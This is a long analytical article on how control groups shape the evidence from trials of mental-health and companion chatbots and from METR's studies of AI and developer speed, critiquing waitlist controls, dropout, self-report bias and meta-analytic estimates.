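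Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, and most had a favourable view of AI before they started. In the same situation, people who worked with imaginary AI overrated their own performance. Here, expectation and a wish to please would both bias the ratings in favour of the chatbots over assessment only, perhaps about equally for both chatbots.

The paper is inconsistent about how many people answered the final questionnaire. According to its text, 28 people in the therapy group, 36 in the ChatGPT group and 28 in the assessment-only group answered it, which means that 55 dropped out. The table of participants' characteristics lists 76 dropouts, which leaves 15, 32 and 24 people. The table may also count people who skipped sessions as dropouts, but that can't explain the discrepancy in the assessment-only group, which had no sessions.

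Recalculating the paper's test for uneven dropout from the numbers in the table gives exactly the reported result, so the researchers evidently used those numbers at least once. If those numbers are right, the therapy chatbot's result depends on final scores from 15 people. The statistical analysis includes everyone, but it relies on the assumption that people who left would have changed much like similar people who stayed. People with a more positive attitude to AI were more likely to stay, which makes it less safe to generalise from the final scores.

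### Therabot and its waitlist

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested a chatbot called Therabot on people with more serious problems. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waitlist. Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

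Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), describes a trial of 106 people who used Therabot and improved significantly. Those 106 were only the treatment group. Another 104 people were on a waitlist for comparison, but a reader of the announcement could mistake the trial for a one-group study.

Therabot's users received daily prompts and knew they were getting a new AI treatment. Staff also read every message in near real time and intervened when they thought it clinically necessary, as Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told regulators later that year. People on the waitlist had none of this, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot's conversation from the effects of hope, regular reminders or human supervision.

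According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the researchers suggest three reasons for Therabot's success: its basis in proven therapies, its constant availability, and the natural and personal conversation that generative AI allows. All three are plausible, but the trial can't show which of them mattered, if any, because a waitlist provides none of them.

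The ChatMind trial bears on the first of these reasons, because ChatGPT offered availability and natural conversation without a therapeutic programme and did about as well as ChatMind. The result shouldn't be applied directly to Therabot, because the chatbots and their users differed. Jacobson's team trained Therabot on material written by experts and tested it on people with diagnosed or high-risk conditions, whereas ChatMind relied on prompts and other engineering around a generative model, and its users had no diagnosis. Settling the question for Therabot would require a trial comparing it with a general chatbot in similar patients.

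### What the meta-analyses add

Pooling many trials gives more precise averages, but it can't supply a control arm that the trials lacked. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) pools trials in adolescents and young adults. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers adults and chatbots that teach cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes only trials that used the PHQ-9.

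| Meta-analysis | Depression trials | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 17 | −0.43 (−0.62 to −0.23) | −0.37 (−0.58 to −0.17) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 | −0.46 (−1.02 to 0.10) | Not pooled |

Several trials appear in more than one analysis, so the three similar estimates for depression aren't independent. The estimates also mostly concern older technology. In the analysis by Yuan and colleagues, eight of the ten trials tested chatbots that choose from prepared answers, and only two tested a chatbot that generates its own replies.

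Effects also varied widely around the average. Yuan and colleagues calculated a prediction interval of −1.09 to 0.30, which means the true effect in a new, comparable trial would probably lie somewhere between a large benefit and a small harm.

Huang and colleagues' estimate is also questionable because it gives the first Woebot trial, from 2017, an effect of −3.30, which would be extraordinary for any treatment of depression. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* puts the same trial's effect at about 0.44 in Woebot's favour. Mistaking standard errors for standard deviations would inflate the effect about fivefold in a trial of that size, which could explain much of the gap, though Huang and colleagues don't show how they got their number. Leaving the trial out made the results much more consistent and did not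 change the direction of the average. A correction for possibly missing studies reduced the average to −0.13 (−0.47 to 0.21), and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

If weak control arms inflate the apparent benefit of chatbots, effects should be largest against waitlists and smallest against active controls. Feng and colleagues found roughly this pattern for overall mental distress. Chatbots did not significantly outperform active controls, which included usual treatment, and their effects were larger against information controls such as e-books and passive controls such as waitlists.

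Yuan and colleagues found a different order for depression:

| Control arm | Trials | Effect on depression |
|---|---|---|
| Book or e-book | 5 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.30) |
| Waitlist | 3 | −0.19 (−0.33 to −0.05) |
| Usual care | 2 | −0.09 (−0.39 to 0.21) |

Other differences between the trials probably explain this result, since reading a self-help book is unlikely to be worse for depressed people than waiting. Four of the five book trials enrolled young people, with an average age below 27, and those four make up the entire "young" group in the same analysis. The apparent effect of the control arm could therefore be an effect of age.

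Also, 487 of the 814 people in the waitlist comparisons came from a single trial in Malawi, which found almost no benefit (−0.07). The narrow interval for waitlists appears to come from a method that gives large trials most of the weight and doesn't account for disagreement between trials, although the three waitlist trials disagreed strongly. Like the earlier comparisons between trials, this one can't settle the waitlist dispute.

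### Response and remission

Depression trials often convert scores into pass/fail outcomes. "Response" usually means that a person's score has fallen by at least half, and "remission" means that it has fallen below a fixed level, commonly 5 on the PHQ-9, regardless of the starting score.

Some people halve their symptoms or reach remission without treatment. In the trials that Cuijpers and colleagues pooled, 16% of people on waitlists halved their symptoms. The untreated remission rate depends much more than the halving rate on how ill people were at the start, as an extension of the earlier worked example shows. Suppose that people's PHQ-9 scores average 8 in the long run, with a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.6 between the start and end of the trial. The table treats scores as continuous and also shows the effect of a chatbot that lowered everyone's final score by a further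 2.67 points, the difference in the ChatMind trial.

| Starting score | Response, untreated | Remission, untreated | Response, chatbot | Remission, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 15% | 35% | 35% |
| 16 | 12% | 3% | 30% | 10% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.5% | 26% | 3% |

These figures are illustrations, not measured rates, but they show two ways that response and remission rates can mislead. A company could raise its remission rate from 3% to 35% without improving its chatbot by enrolling people who start at 10 instead of 20. Response rates can also make a small benefit sound impressive, because a benefit of 2.67 points on a 27-point scale, which is below the 3.3-point threshold for clinical importance, can more than double the response rate. A response or remission rate is informative only when compared with the rate in a control arm with similar starting scores, and it should be reported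 with the average difference in points.

### What the FDA's advisers said

On 6 November 2025, the Digital Health Advisory Committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed how the agency should evaluate generative AI devices for mental health. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who aren't in therapy. The example patient had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software.

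The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee felt that waitlists "may not be ideal controls for studies of this nature" (*24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). The FDA's minutes are firmer, recording support for "robust comparators beyond wait-list controls" (*Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). The committee also wanted outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, including daily functioning. By that standard, the ChatMind result would look weaker, since its only significant effect was on the PHQ-9.

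Neither document specifies what should replace the waitlist in a trial of the prescription device. For a version that diagnoses and treats people without a clinician, the committee discussed testing whether it performs as well as a device with human involvement. But the two could perform equally because neither works, so the trial would still need an untreated arm or good prior evidence that the supervised device helps. Mondaq's *The AI Chatbot Is In* reports that FDA speakers proposed double-blind, placebo-controlled trials because psychiatric patients often improve on placebo. These trials would need a convincing sham chatbot.

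The committee's advice also covers only medical devices. At the meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, argued that "wellness" products like Ash should remain classified as low-risk under existing guidance. The company says that Ash can't diagnose users and that they should combine it with professional care. If the FDA accepts this distinction between wellness products and medical devices, a support chatbot may reach depressed people without any trial against a robust comparator.

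The committee only advises the FDA. By the meeting, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for mental health. Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025), a law firm's note from that December, still describes no approvals of this kind.

### The case for waitlists in early trials

Waitlist controls are cheap, and everyone who volunteers eventually gets the treatment. Trials that use them also need fewer participants. Detecting a d of 0.47 over a waitlist with 80% power takes about 70 people per arm, while detecting an advantage of 0.2 over a good active control would take nearly 400. A small waitlist trial can therefore show developers that their chatbot doesn't beat a waitlist before they pay for a large trial.

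At the FDA meeting, Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, recommended that developers first establish that a chatbot can safely affect the problem it targets, and only then test its efficacy in trials. She did not defend waitlists specifically, but they suit the first stage, when the main questions are whether people will use the chatbot, whether it harms them and whether anything changes.

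Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute offered another defence when John Torous, a psychiatrist, raised the concern that many of the studies behind her organisation's favourable review of digital tools used waitlists or inactive controls. Pearson accepted the point, but added that digital tools help most when people receive no other care. For the FDA's example patient, who refuses therapy, the realistic alternative to the chatbot is nothing.

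This is a good argument for an untreated group but a weaker one for a waitlist, because people who have refused therapy aren't waiting for it. Untreated groups are also becoming harder to find. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, by Druart, Faria and colleagues, cites a recent British study in which 37% of adults had used chatbots for emotional or mental health support. For those people, the alternative to a therapy chatbot may be ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues had to forbid their control group from using it as a therapist.

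Druart, Torous and colleagues plan to review every trial published since 2023 in which patients used a chatbot based on a language model. They will record what each control group received, why the researchers chose it, and whether it matched the chatbot in ways that could raise patients' hopes or hold their attention. They suspect that many controls are far less engaging than the chatbots, which would inflate the apparent benefit, but warn that a control with helpful ingredients can hide a real benefit. They had not begun full screening of the trials when they submitted the plan, which was published in March 2026.

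## Chatbots for personal advice, company and well-being

The depression trials compared people who had a chatbot with people who didn't. Trials of chatbots as advisers or companions often give everyone a chatbot and vary only the topic or the chatbot's manner. That design can show whether one kind of conversation is better than another, but not whether people would have done better without one.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a large trial of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The 2,302 participants were broadly representative of British adults. Each chose health, careers or relationships as an area of interest, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine kinds of 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In eight arms, participants discussed a problem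 from their chosen area. These arms differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions called for specific or general advice, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details. In the ninth arm, about 250 people chatted with the same model about a hobby or interest.

Everyone answered questionnaires just before the conversation, just after it, and two to three weeks later. The questions covered mood, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life. About 95% came back for the last round, with no sign that dropout differed between arms. The researchers condensed 90 questions into a single well-being score, whose units are roughly standard deviations.

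Immediately after the conversation, the change in well-being was 0.09 worse in the advice arms than in the hobby arm (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). By the follow-up, it was only 0.02 worse (−0.07 to 0.04), so a session of advice is unlikely to have had any worthwhile lasting advantage over a chat about hobbies.

The early gap in well-being would appear even if both groups felt better, as long as the hobby group gained more. Luettgau and colleagues describe the gap as a temporary reduction in well-being, but they also say that the hobby conversations gave people a temporary lift and that well-being later returned to roughly its starting level. A study of the hobby group alone could have reported that lift as a benefit of chatbots.

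### What the hobby arm changed

The advice arms produced several results that would have looked impressive, or alarming, on their own.

| Result at the follow-up | Advice arms | Hobby arm |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the chatbot's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much more followers than non-followers said the advice made them feel better (5-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| How much more followers' well-being improved than non-followers' | 0.11 | 0.17 |
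| Got worse on a short depression or anxiety questionnaire | About 6–8% | About 6–8% |

In the advice arms, three-quarters of people followed the chatbot's advice, and those who did ended up happier than those who didn't. In the hobby arm, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies also ended up happier than those who didn't, by at least as much. Without the hobby arm, the researchers could not have seen that the difference also occurs without personal advice. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better later.

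The last row could have led to the opposite mistake. Over two to three weeks, some participants crossed the cut-off for likely depression or anxiety, or worsened by at least two points. If the study had had only one group, readers might have blamed the chatbot, but people who had talked about hobbies got worse about as often. Each questionnaire has only two questions, so an ordinary bad week can push someone over the cut-off.

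The 59.5% is an imperfect floor rate for following advice, because the hobby chatbot also gave suggestions, though fewer, and trying a new board game is easier than confronting a manager. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have done what they already intended to do, such as going to bed earlier because they were tired. To measure the influence of the advice, a trial would need an arm in which people describe a problem, get no advice, and later say what they did about it.

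The trial also shows how a comparison between two versions of a chatbot can mislead. Well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher when the model could see personal details than when it couldn't, but the personalised arms did no better than the hobby arm (the estimated difference was almost exactly zero). A company could still truthfully advertise the 0.05 difference as an improvement due to personalisation.

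### What it could not show

Every arm of the study used a chatbot. The hobby chat is an active control for the effect of a pleasant conversation with a machine, so the comparison can test whether the advice itself helps. It can't show whether asking a chatbot is better than leaving the problem alone, because both kinds of conversation could have helped or harmed people slightly compared with no conversation. The second half of the paper's title, "but it does not improve their well-being", is therefore stronger than the comparison supports.

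The return to roughly the starting level makes a large lasting effect of either kind unlikely. Participants weren't chosen for low scores, and their scores at different times correlated at 0.89 or more, which leaves little room for regression to the mean. A more serious limitation is that the trial used a very broad score to measure the effect of one conversation. Sorting out a problem at work might not noticeably change someone's answers to 90 questions about their life. But participants' direct ratings of whether the advice had made them feel better didn't favour the advice arms either, so the broad score probably didn't miss much.

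### Journaling on the same topics

Researchers can also separate a chatbot's effect from the effect of reflecting on a topic by asking some people to write about the topic without a chatbot. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared 334 people who talked to GPT-4 with 193 who wrote journal entries. Both groups answered the same prompts, such as describing a time when they felt depressed, and rated their current happiness from 0 to 100 after each topic. The chatbot users reported being happier after nine of the twelve shared topics, and the difference was largest for unpleasant topics.

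A difference in timing weakens the comparison. The journal entries averaged about 12 words and took around a minute each, while each chatbot conversation took about five minutes. Total time was similar only because the journaling group covered more topics. Someone who wrote about hurt feelings therefore rated their mood soon after recalling them, while a chatbot user had several more minutes for the feeling to fade. Fading alone would produce a larger advantage for the chatbot after unpleasant topics than after pleasant ones, which is the pattern the researchers found.

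Heffner and colleagues attribute the difference to the chatbot's replies, because people's first messages to the chatbot closely resembled the journal entries in length, tone and content. This is good evidence that the two groups approached the task in the same way. But after that, the groups differed in how long they spent as well as in whether they received replies. Only a comparison group that kept writing for five minutes could separate the effect of the replies from the effect of the extra time.

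The researchers also don't seem to have assigned people to the chatbot at random. They describe collecting the two samples separately, and the chatbot users were on average 7.6 years older, a gap of more than five standard errors that random assignment would almost never produce. The main pattern held after adjustment for age, gender, education and depression, but adjustment can't account for unmeasured differences.

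People also rated their momentary happiness only after each task, so "increasing happiness" in the title means only that they were happier than people who had just finished a journal entry. Writing briefly about a painful memory may have lowered people's mood, and the conversation may just have lowered it less. The study included no later measurement, so it can't show whether any advantage lasted.

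### Warm and cold chatbots over a month

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared five versions of a chatbot that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. The researchers made them by adjusting the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in a relationship, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

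In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. A study of only relationship-seeking chatbots would have missed this. People didn't find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful at any stage.

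The results for attachment were different. Each week, the researchers asked how sad people felt when their conversations ended. Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week on average across all the versions, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. If the researchers had tested only a warm chatbot, they would probably have attributed the whole rise to its friendliness. Comparing the versions showed that friendliness made the rise somewhat steeper and sadness about 6 points higher on average, but much of the increase also occurred with chatbots designed to be distant.

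All of these people used a chatbot. The closest thing to an untreated group was a second trial, in which 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later. One short conversation is unlikely to affect anyone's health a month later, so this group can reasonably stand in for an untreated group if its members resembled the daily users. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health, although the chatbots appealed to users early on.

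An arm without any chatbot use would have been hard to create, because a third of the daily users had already used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly general-purpose products like ChatGPT.

### The 28-day trial and its reference group

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI had earlier run a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. They randomly assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, by text or voice. Again, every arm used a chatbot. Participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the start, but there was no untreated group to compare them with. The press gave more coverage to another finding, that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day tended to fare worse.

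The researchers compared the personal and non-personal arms with the open-ended arm, where people could discuss anything, including their personal problems. Critics of the trial objected to this reference group and argued that the non-personal arm would have been a better placebo, because people in it used the chatbot without the intimacy of personal conversation.

They are right about which comparison isolates personal conversation, but this flaw is easy to repair. The difference between the personal and non-personal arms follows directly from the other two:

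(personal − open-ended) − (non-personal − open-ended) = personal − non-personal

Anyone with the data can calculate that difference and its margin of error. No reanalysis can supply the missing arm without a chatbot.

The critics also objected to the finding about heavy users, because nobody assigned people to use the chatbot for longer, and lonely people may simply have used it more. This is a strong objection. Their proposed remedy, to analyse the change in loneliness instead of the final score, is less useful. The original analysis already adjusted for starting loneliness, and with that adjustment the two versions give the same answer:

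final score = a + b × starting score + c × daily use

final score − starting score = a + (b − 1) × starting score + c × daily use

The coefficient for daily use is c in both. The critics also said that the main lesson of the trial should be the average fall in loneliness, but that is the only one of its results with no comparison group.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) reports a different outcome from the same trial: whether people would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The non-personal conversations are a useful comparison because they also involved a month of daily chatbot use, so familiarity with the technology doesn't seem to explain the shift. The evidence is strongest for the comparison between assigned topics,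 because people in the open-ended arm chose how personal to be.

In two experiments, Shi and colleagues compared AI support with support from a human listener. Participants recalled an emotional experience, said whether they would rather share it with a human or an AI, and then had a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, assigned at random. They rated AI support higher than human support only if they had preferred an AI. A study that let people choose their partner could therefore find AI support better because of who chose it. The human listeners were other participants, so the experiments don't show how AI compares with a close friend or a therapist.

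*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026) comes closer to providing the missing comparison. Researchers asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The instruction made people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and led them to eat more dinners alone. The control group could still use AI, so the experiment measures the effect of extra personal use and of being told to do it. Shi and colleagues' findings about choice suggest that people who start such conversations on their own may react differently.

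This result doesn't necessarily contradict the fall in loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Loneliness can fall even if a chatbot does harm, if it would have fallen further without the chatbot. The two trials involved different people, so it would be wrong to subtract one result from the other.

### Students who got worse without the app

Participants can also get worse during a study for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A study without a control arm may then find no improvement and miss a real benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from a six-week trial of Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to the app or a waitlist during the autumn term of 2024. The waitlist group kept their usual college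 support and had no access to the app, but they may have used other chatbots.

| Measure | App group | Waitlist group | What the app group alone would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Stable | Fell | No benefit |
| Flourishing (meaning, engagement and relationships) | Stable | Fell slightly | No benefit |
| Positive mood overall | No significant change | No significant change | No benefit |
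| Resilience | Rose | Stable | A benefit of about the right size |
| Belonging | Rose | Roughly stable | A benefit of about the right size |
| Loneliness | Fell | Fell less | Too large a benefit |

For mindfulness, the estimated gap between the groups widened by about 0.6 points over the six weeks. If the app group's average didn't change, the whole benefit was avoiding a decline, and a before-and-after study would have found no effect. Neither group's positive mood changed significantly, but by week six the app group's was higher (d = 0.33). For loneliness, a before-and-after study would have overstated the app's benefit, because students on the waitlist also became less lonely during the term.

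The evidence for these benefits is modest. Six of the eight main measures of well-being differed significantly, or nearly so, between the groups over time (p-values from 0.02 to 0.07), and a seventh, flourishing, had a p-value of 0.03. None of these results would remain significant after a strict correction for eight tests, but so many results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance alone. There was no significant benefit for depression, anxiety or stress.

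Three of the six authors also have ties to the company behind Flourish. Cachia and Zhao work for it and sit on its board, and Julian De Freitas advises it and owns shares in it. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts of interest. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data.

Cachia and colleagues acknowledge the usual limits of a waitlist but cite students' comments as further evidence that the app helped. Of the students who described using it, 58% mentioned better overall well-being. These comments can't settle whether the app helped, since the students in the experiment by von Felten and colleagues also praised an ordinary mouse as smoother when they thought it used AI.

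Waiting might itself have caused some of the decline. But loneliness also fell in the waitlist group, so waiting didn't make every outcome worse, and midterm exams that term could plausibly explain the drop in mindfulness.

Cachia and colleagues distinguish "boosting", where the app group improves, from "buffering", where it holds steady while the control group declines. The distinction is useful for describing what happened to the students, but the app's effect may be the same in both cases. An app that always adds half a point to a student's well-being would appear to boost in a quiet month, when untreated students stay level, and to buffer in an exam month, when they lose half a point. To show that an app specifically protects people from stress, researchers would have to run the trial in both kinds of month and find a larger difference between the groups in the stressful one.

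## Software developers who felt faster

Researchers can check claims about speed by timing the work, but they can usually check claims about mood only against the same people's other answers. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, timed experienced programmers working with and without AI. The programmers thought AI was saving them time, but on average their work took longer with it.

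In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After they had made these forecasts, the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The tasks where AI was not allowed served as the control, so the same developer could work under both conditions.

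When the rules allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers estimated the effect with this model, in which "AI allowed" is either 1 or 0:

log(time) = α + β × AI allowed + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

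change in time = exp(β) − 1

The raw averages differ by 34%, partly because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. After using the forecast to adjust for difficulty, tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
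| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured in the experiment | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' final estimate implies a time of 80 minutes with AI, while the experiment's estimate is 119 minutes.

### Why random assignment exposed the gap

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long, as their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody can observe on a single task.

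Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI removes two problems. People may underestimate how long all their work will take, so comparing the developers' forecasts with their times on AI tasks could not have isolated AI's effect. The tasks without AI show how large that general error is. If developers had chosen when to use AI, they might have saved it for tasks that suited it or tasks they dreaded, which would have skewed the comparison.

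The measured times were themselves mostly self-reported, but where the researchers could compare self-reports with screen recordings, the slowdown was similar, at 24% in the self-reports and 25% in the recordings. The developers could not tell how long the work would have taken without AI, even though they could report how long it had taken.

Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain why the developers felt faster. Some found that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards, so they may have mistaken ease for speed or knowingly given up speed for ease. People in the sham-AI experiments also overestimated how well they had done with AI, but these developers used real tools, so expectation may not be the whole explanation.

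### Objections to the study

The developers knew when they were using AI, and several said the experiment had led them to overuse it. Only 44% had used Cursor before. The paper at first showed a speed-up for the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. A second developer later reported over 100 hours, and including that person's tasks changes the estimate for experienced users from about 25% faster to roughly no change.

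Developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code is not necessarily more useful. Uneven dropout probably doesn't explain the slowdown, because it was still 21% among developers who finished all their assigned tasks except any they deliberately dropped.

With only 16 developers, the slowdown is uncertain. Its confidence interval almost reaches zero, and it is somewhat wider under a method that treats the developers as a sample from a larger population. The evidence that developers overestimated AI's benefit is stronger, because their estimate of a 20% time saving would have been too high even if AI had made no difference.

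AI's effect may be quite different in other settings. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that effects vary between settings as much as they do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, the probability that AI slows developers down on average was only 66% to 79%, and repeated trials could find anything from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to 193% more. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial at Google in which 96 engineers were given the same task. AI reduced the time it took by about 21%, also with a wide interval. METR's developers knew their projects unusually well, which probably left less for AI to contribute.

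The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from February to June 2025, so it can't show whether current tools slow down the same people.

### The repeat that developers did not want to join

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in a wider range of projects.

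| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Repeat, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Repeat, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative numbers mean that tasks took less time. METR (2026) reports "a speedup of -18%" for returning developers, which a reader could easily mistake for a slowdown. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objects to posts that wrongly claim METR found an 18% productivity boost. The intervals for both groups include zero, and the larger estimate comes from only ten people. A rough pooling of the two groups, weighted by precision, gives 6% less time, with an interval from 16% less to 5% more.

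METR considers even these numbers unreliable, because developers were avoiding the control condition. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

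Random assignment can't fix this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. Suppose AI halves the time for 40% of a developer's work and makes no difference to the rest. Work that used to take 100 hours then takes 80, a 20% reduction. If the developer withholds three-quarters of the work that AI speeds up, the experiment covers 70 hours of work, which AI reduces to 65. The experiment would correctly find a 7% reduction for the submitted tasks but miss most of the benefit.

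This is why METR thinks its results probably understate the speed-up. METR assumes that the missing developers and tasks would have benefited more from AI, but the first experiment showed that developers' expectations can be badly wrong. Still, the argument about withheld tasks only requires developers to know which tasks suit AI best, and they can know this even if they are too optimistic about AI overall. METR adds that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

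METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers who refused to work without AI might have agreed at the old rate, so the refusals alone do not measure how much more developers had come to value AI.

Tasks had also become harder to time, because a developer could start an AI agent on one task and work on something else until it finished. Counting the wait as time spent on the first task makes AI look slower than it is, but excluding it requires the developer to keep track of several overlapping jobs. METR thought this problem was less severe than the missing tasks. It still believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it bases this partly on conversations with them and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

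### Speed and value

Even a perfect measurement of time may not show how much more useful work people do, because people take on different tasks once AI makes some of them faster. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes. Each item takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change. The engineer still divides the day equally, and now produces four documents and eight code changes.

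| Measure of uplift | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On the old tasks | The old day's work took 8 hours and now takes 6 | +33% |
| In value | √(documents × code changes) rises from 4 to about 5.7 | +41% |
| On the new tasks | The new day's work takes 8 hours and would have taken 12 | +50% |

The square root reflects one possible assumption about what the engineer values, that extra code changes are worth less when there are too few documents to go with them. If each code change took five hours without AI and one hour with it, the three results would be 67%, 124% and 200%. The more AI changes how long tasks take relative to each other, the more the result depends on the measure.

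METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks". Someone might spend 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would otherwise have taken 120 hours. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the person appears to work 3.9 times as fast, even if the website has little value.

The value result falls between the other two if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time sensibly. The developers in the first experiment did not know this, so the order could differ in practice.

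Measures of output have a similar problem. Kim's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on MIT and Wharton research using data from more than 100,000 developers. Agents that edit code alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and the number of proposed changes by 65%, but software releases by only 20%.

### A survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, managers and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For questions about value, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much with AI.

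METR asked respondents three questions about value, which the Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* reproduces. It asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them, how many months they would have taken to deliver last month's value without AI, and what fraction of their current value they could produce if they lost the tools. The last two answers should be reciprocals, because someone who would need two months without AI should be able to deliver half the value in one. METR found a meaningful discrepancy between them, although answers to the value questions were moderately correlated.

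The researchers also scored respondents for suspicious answers, such as claiming to have used AI agents for longer than language models, and removed 10 of the original 359. About a third gave no suspicious answers.

These checks can catch careless respondents, but not a mistake that affects all of someone's answers. If a person overestimates how much time AI saves, their estimates of speed, value and replacement staff will probably all be too high, and so consistent with one another. The developers in the first experiment were also consistent. They expected AI to save 24% of their time and later said it had saved 20%, but the measured times showed that they took longer with it.

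The survey's estimate for the past has the same weakness. The median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR notes that this roughly matches what the developers in its first experiment believed at the time, since a 24% time saving means working about 1.3 times as fast. But those developers were slower with AI. The estimate may have been right for the wider range of people in the survey, but matching a belief that the experiment contradicted is not evidence for it.

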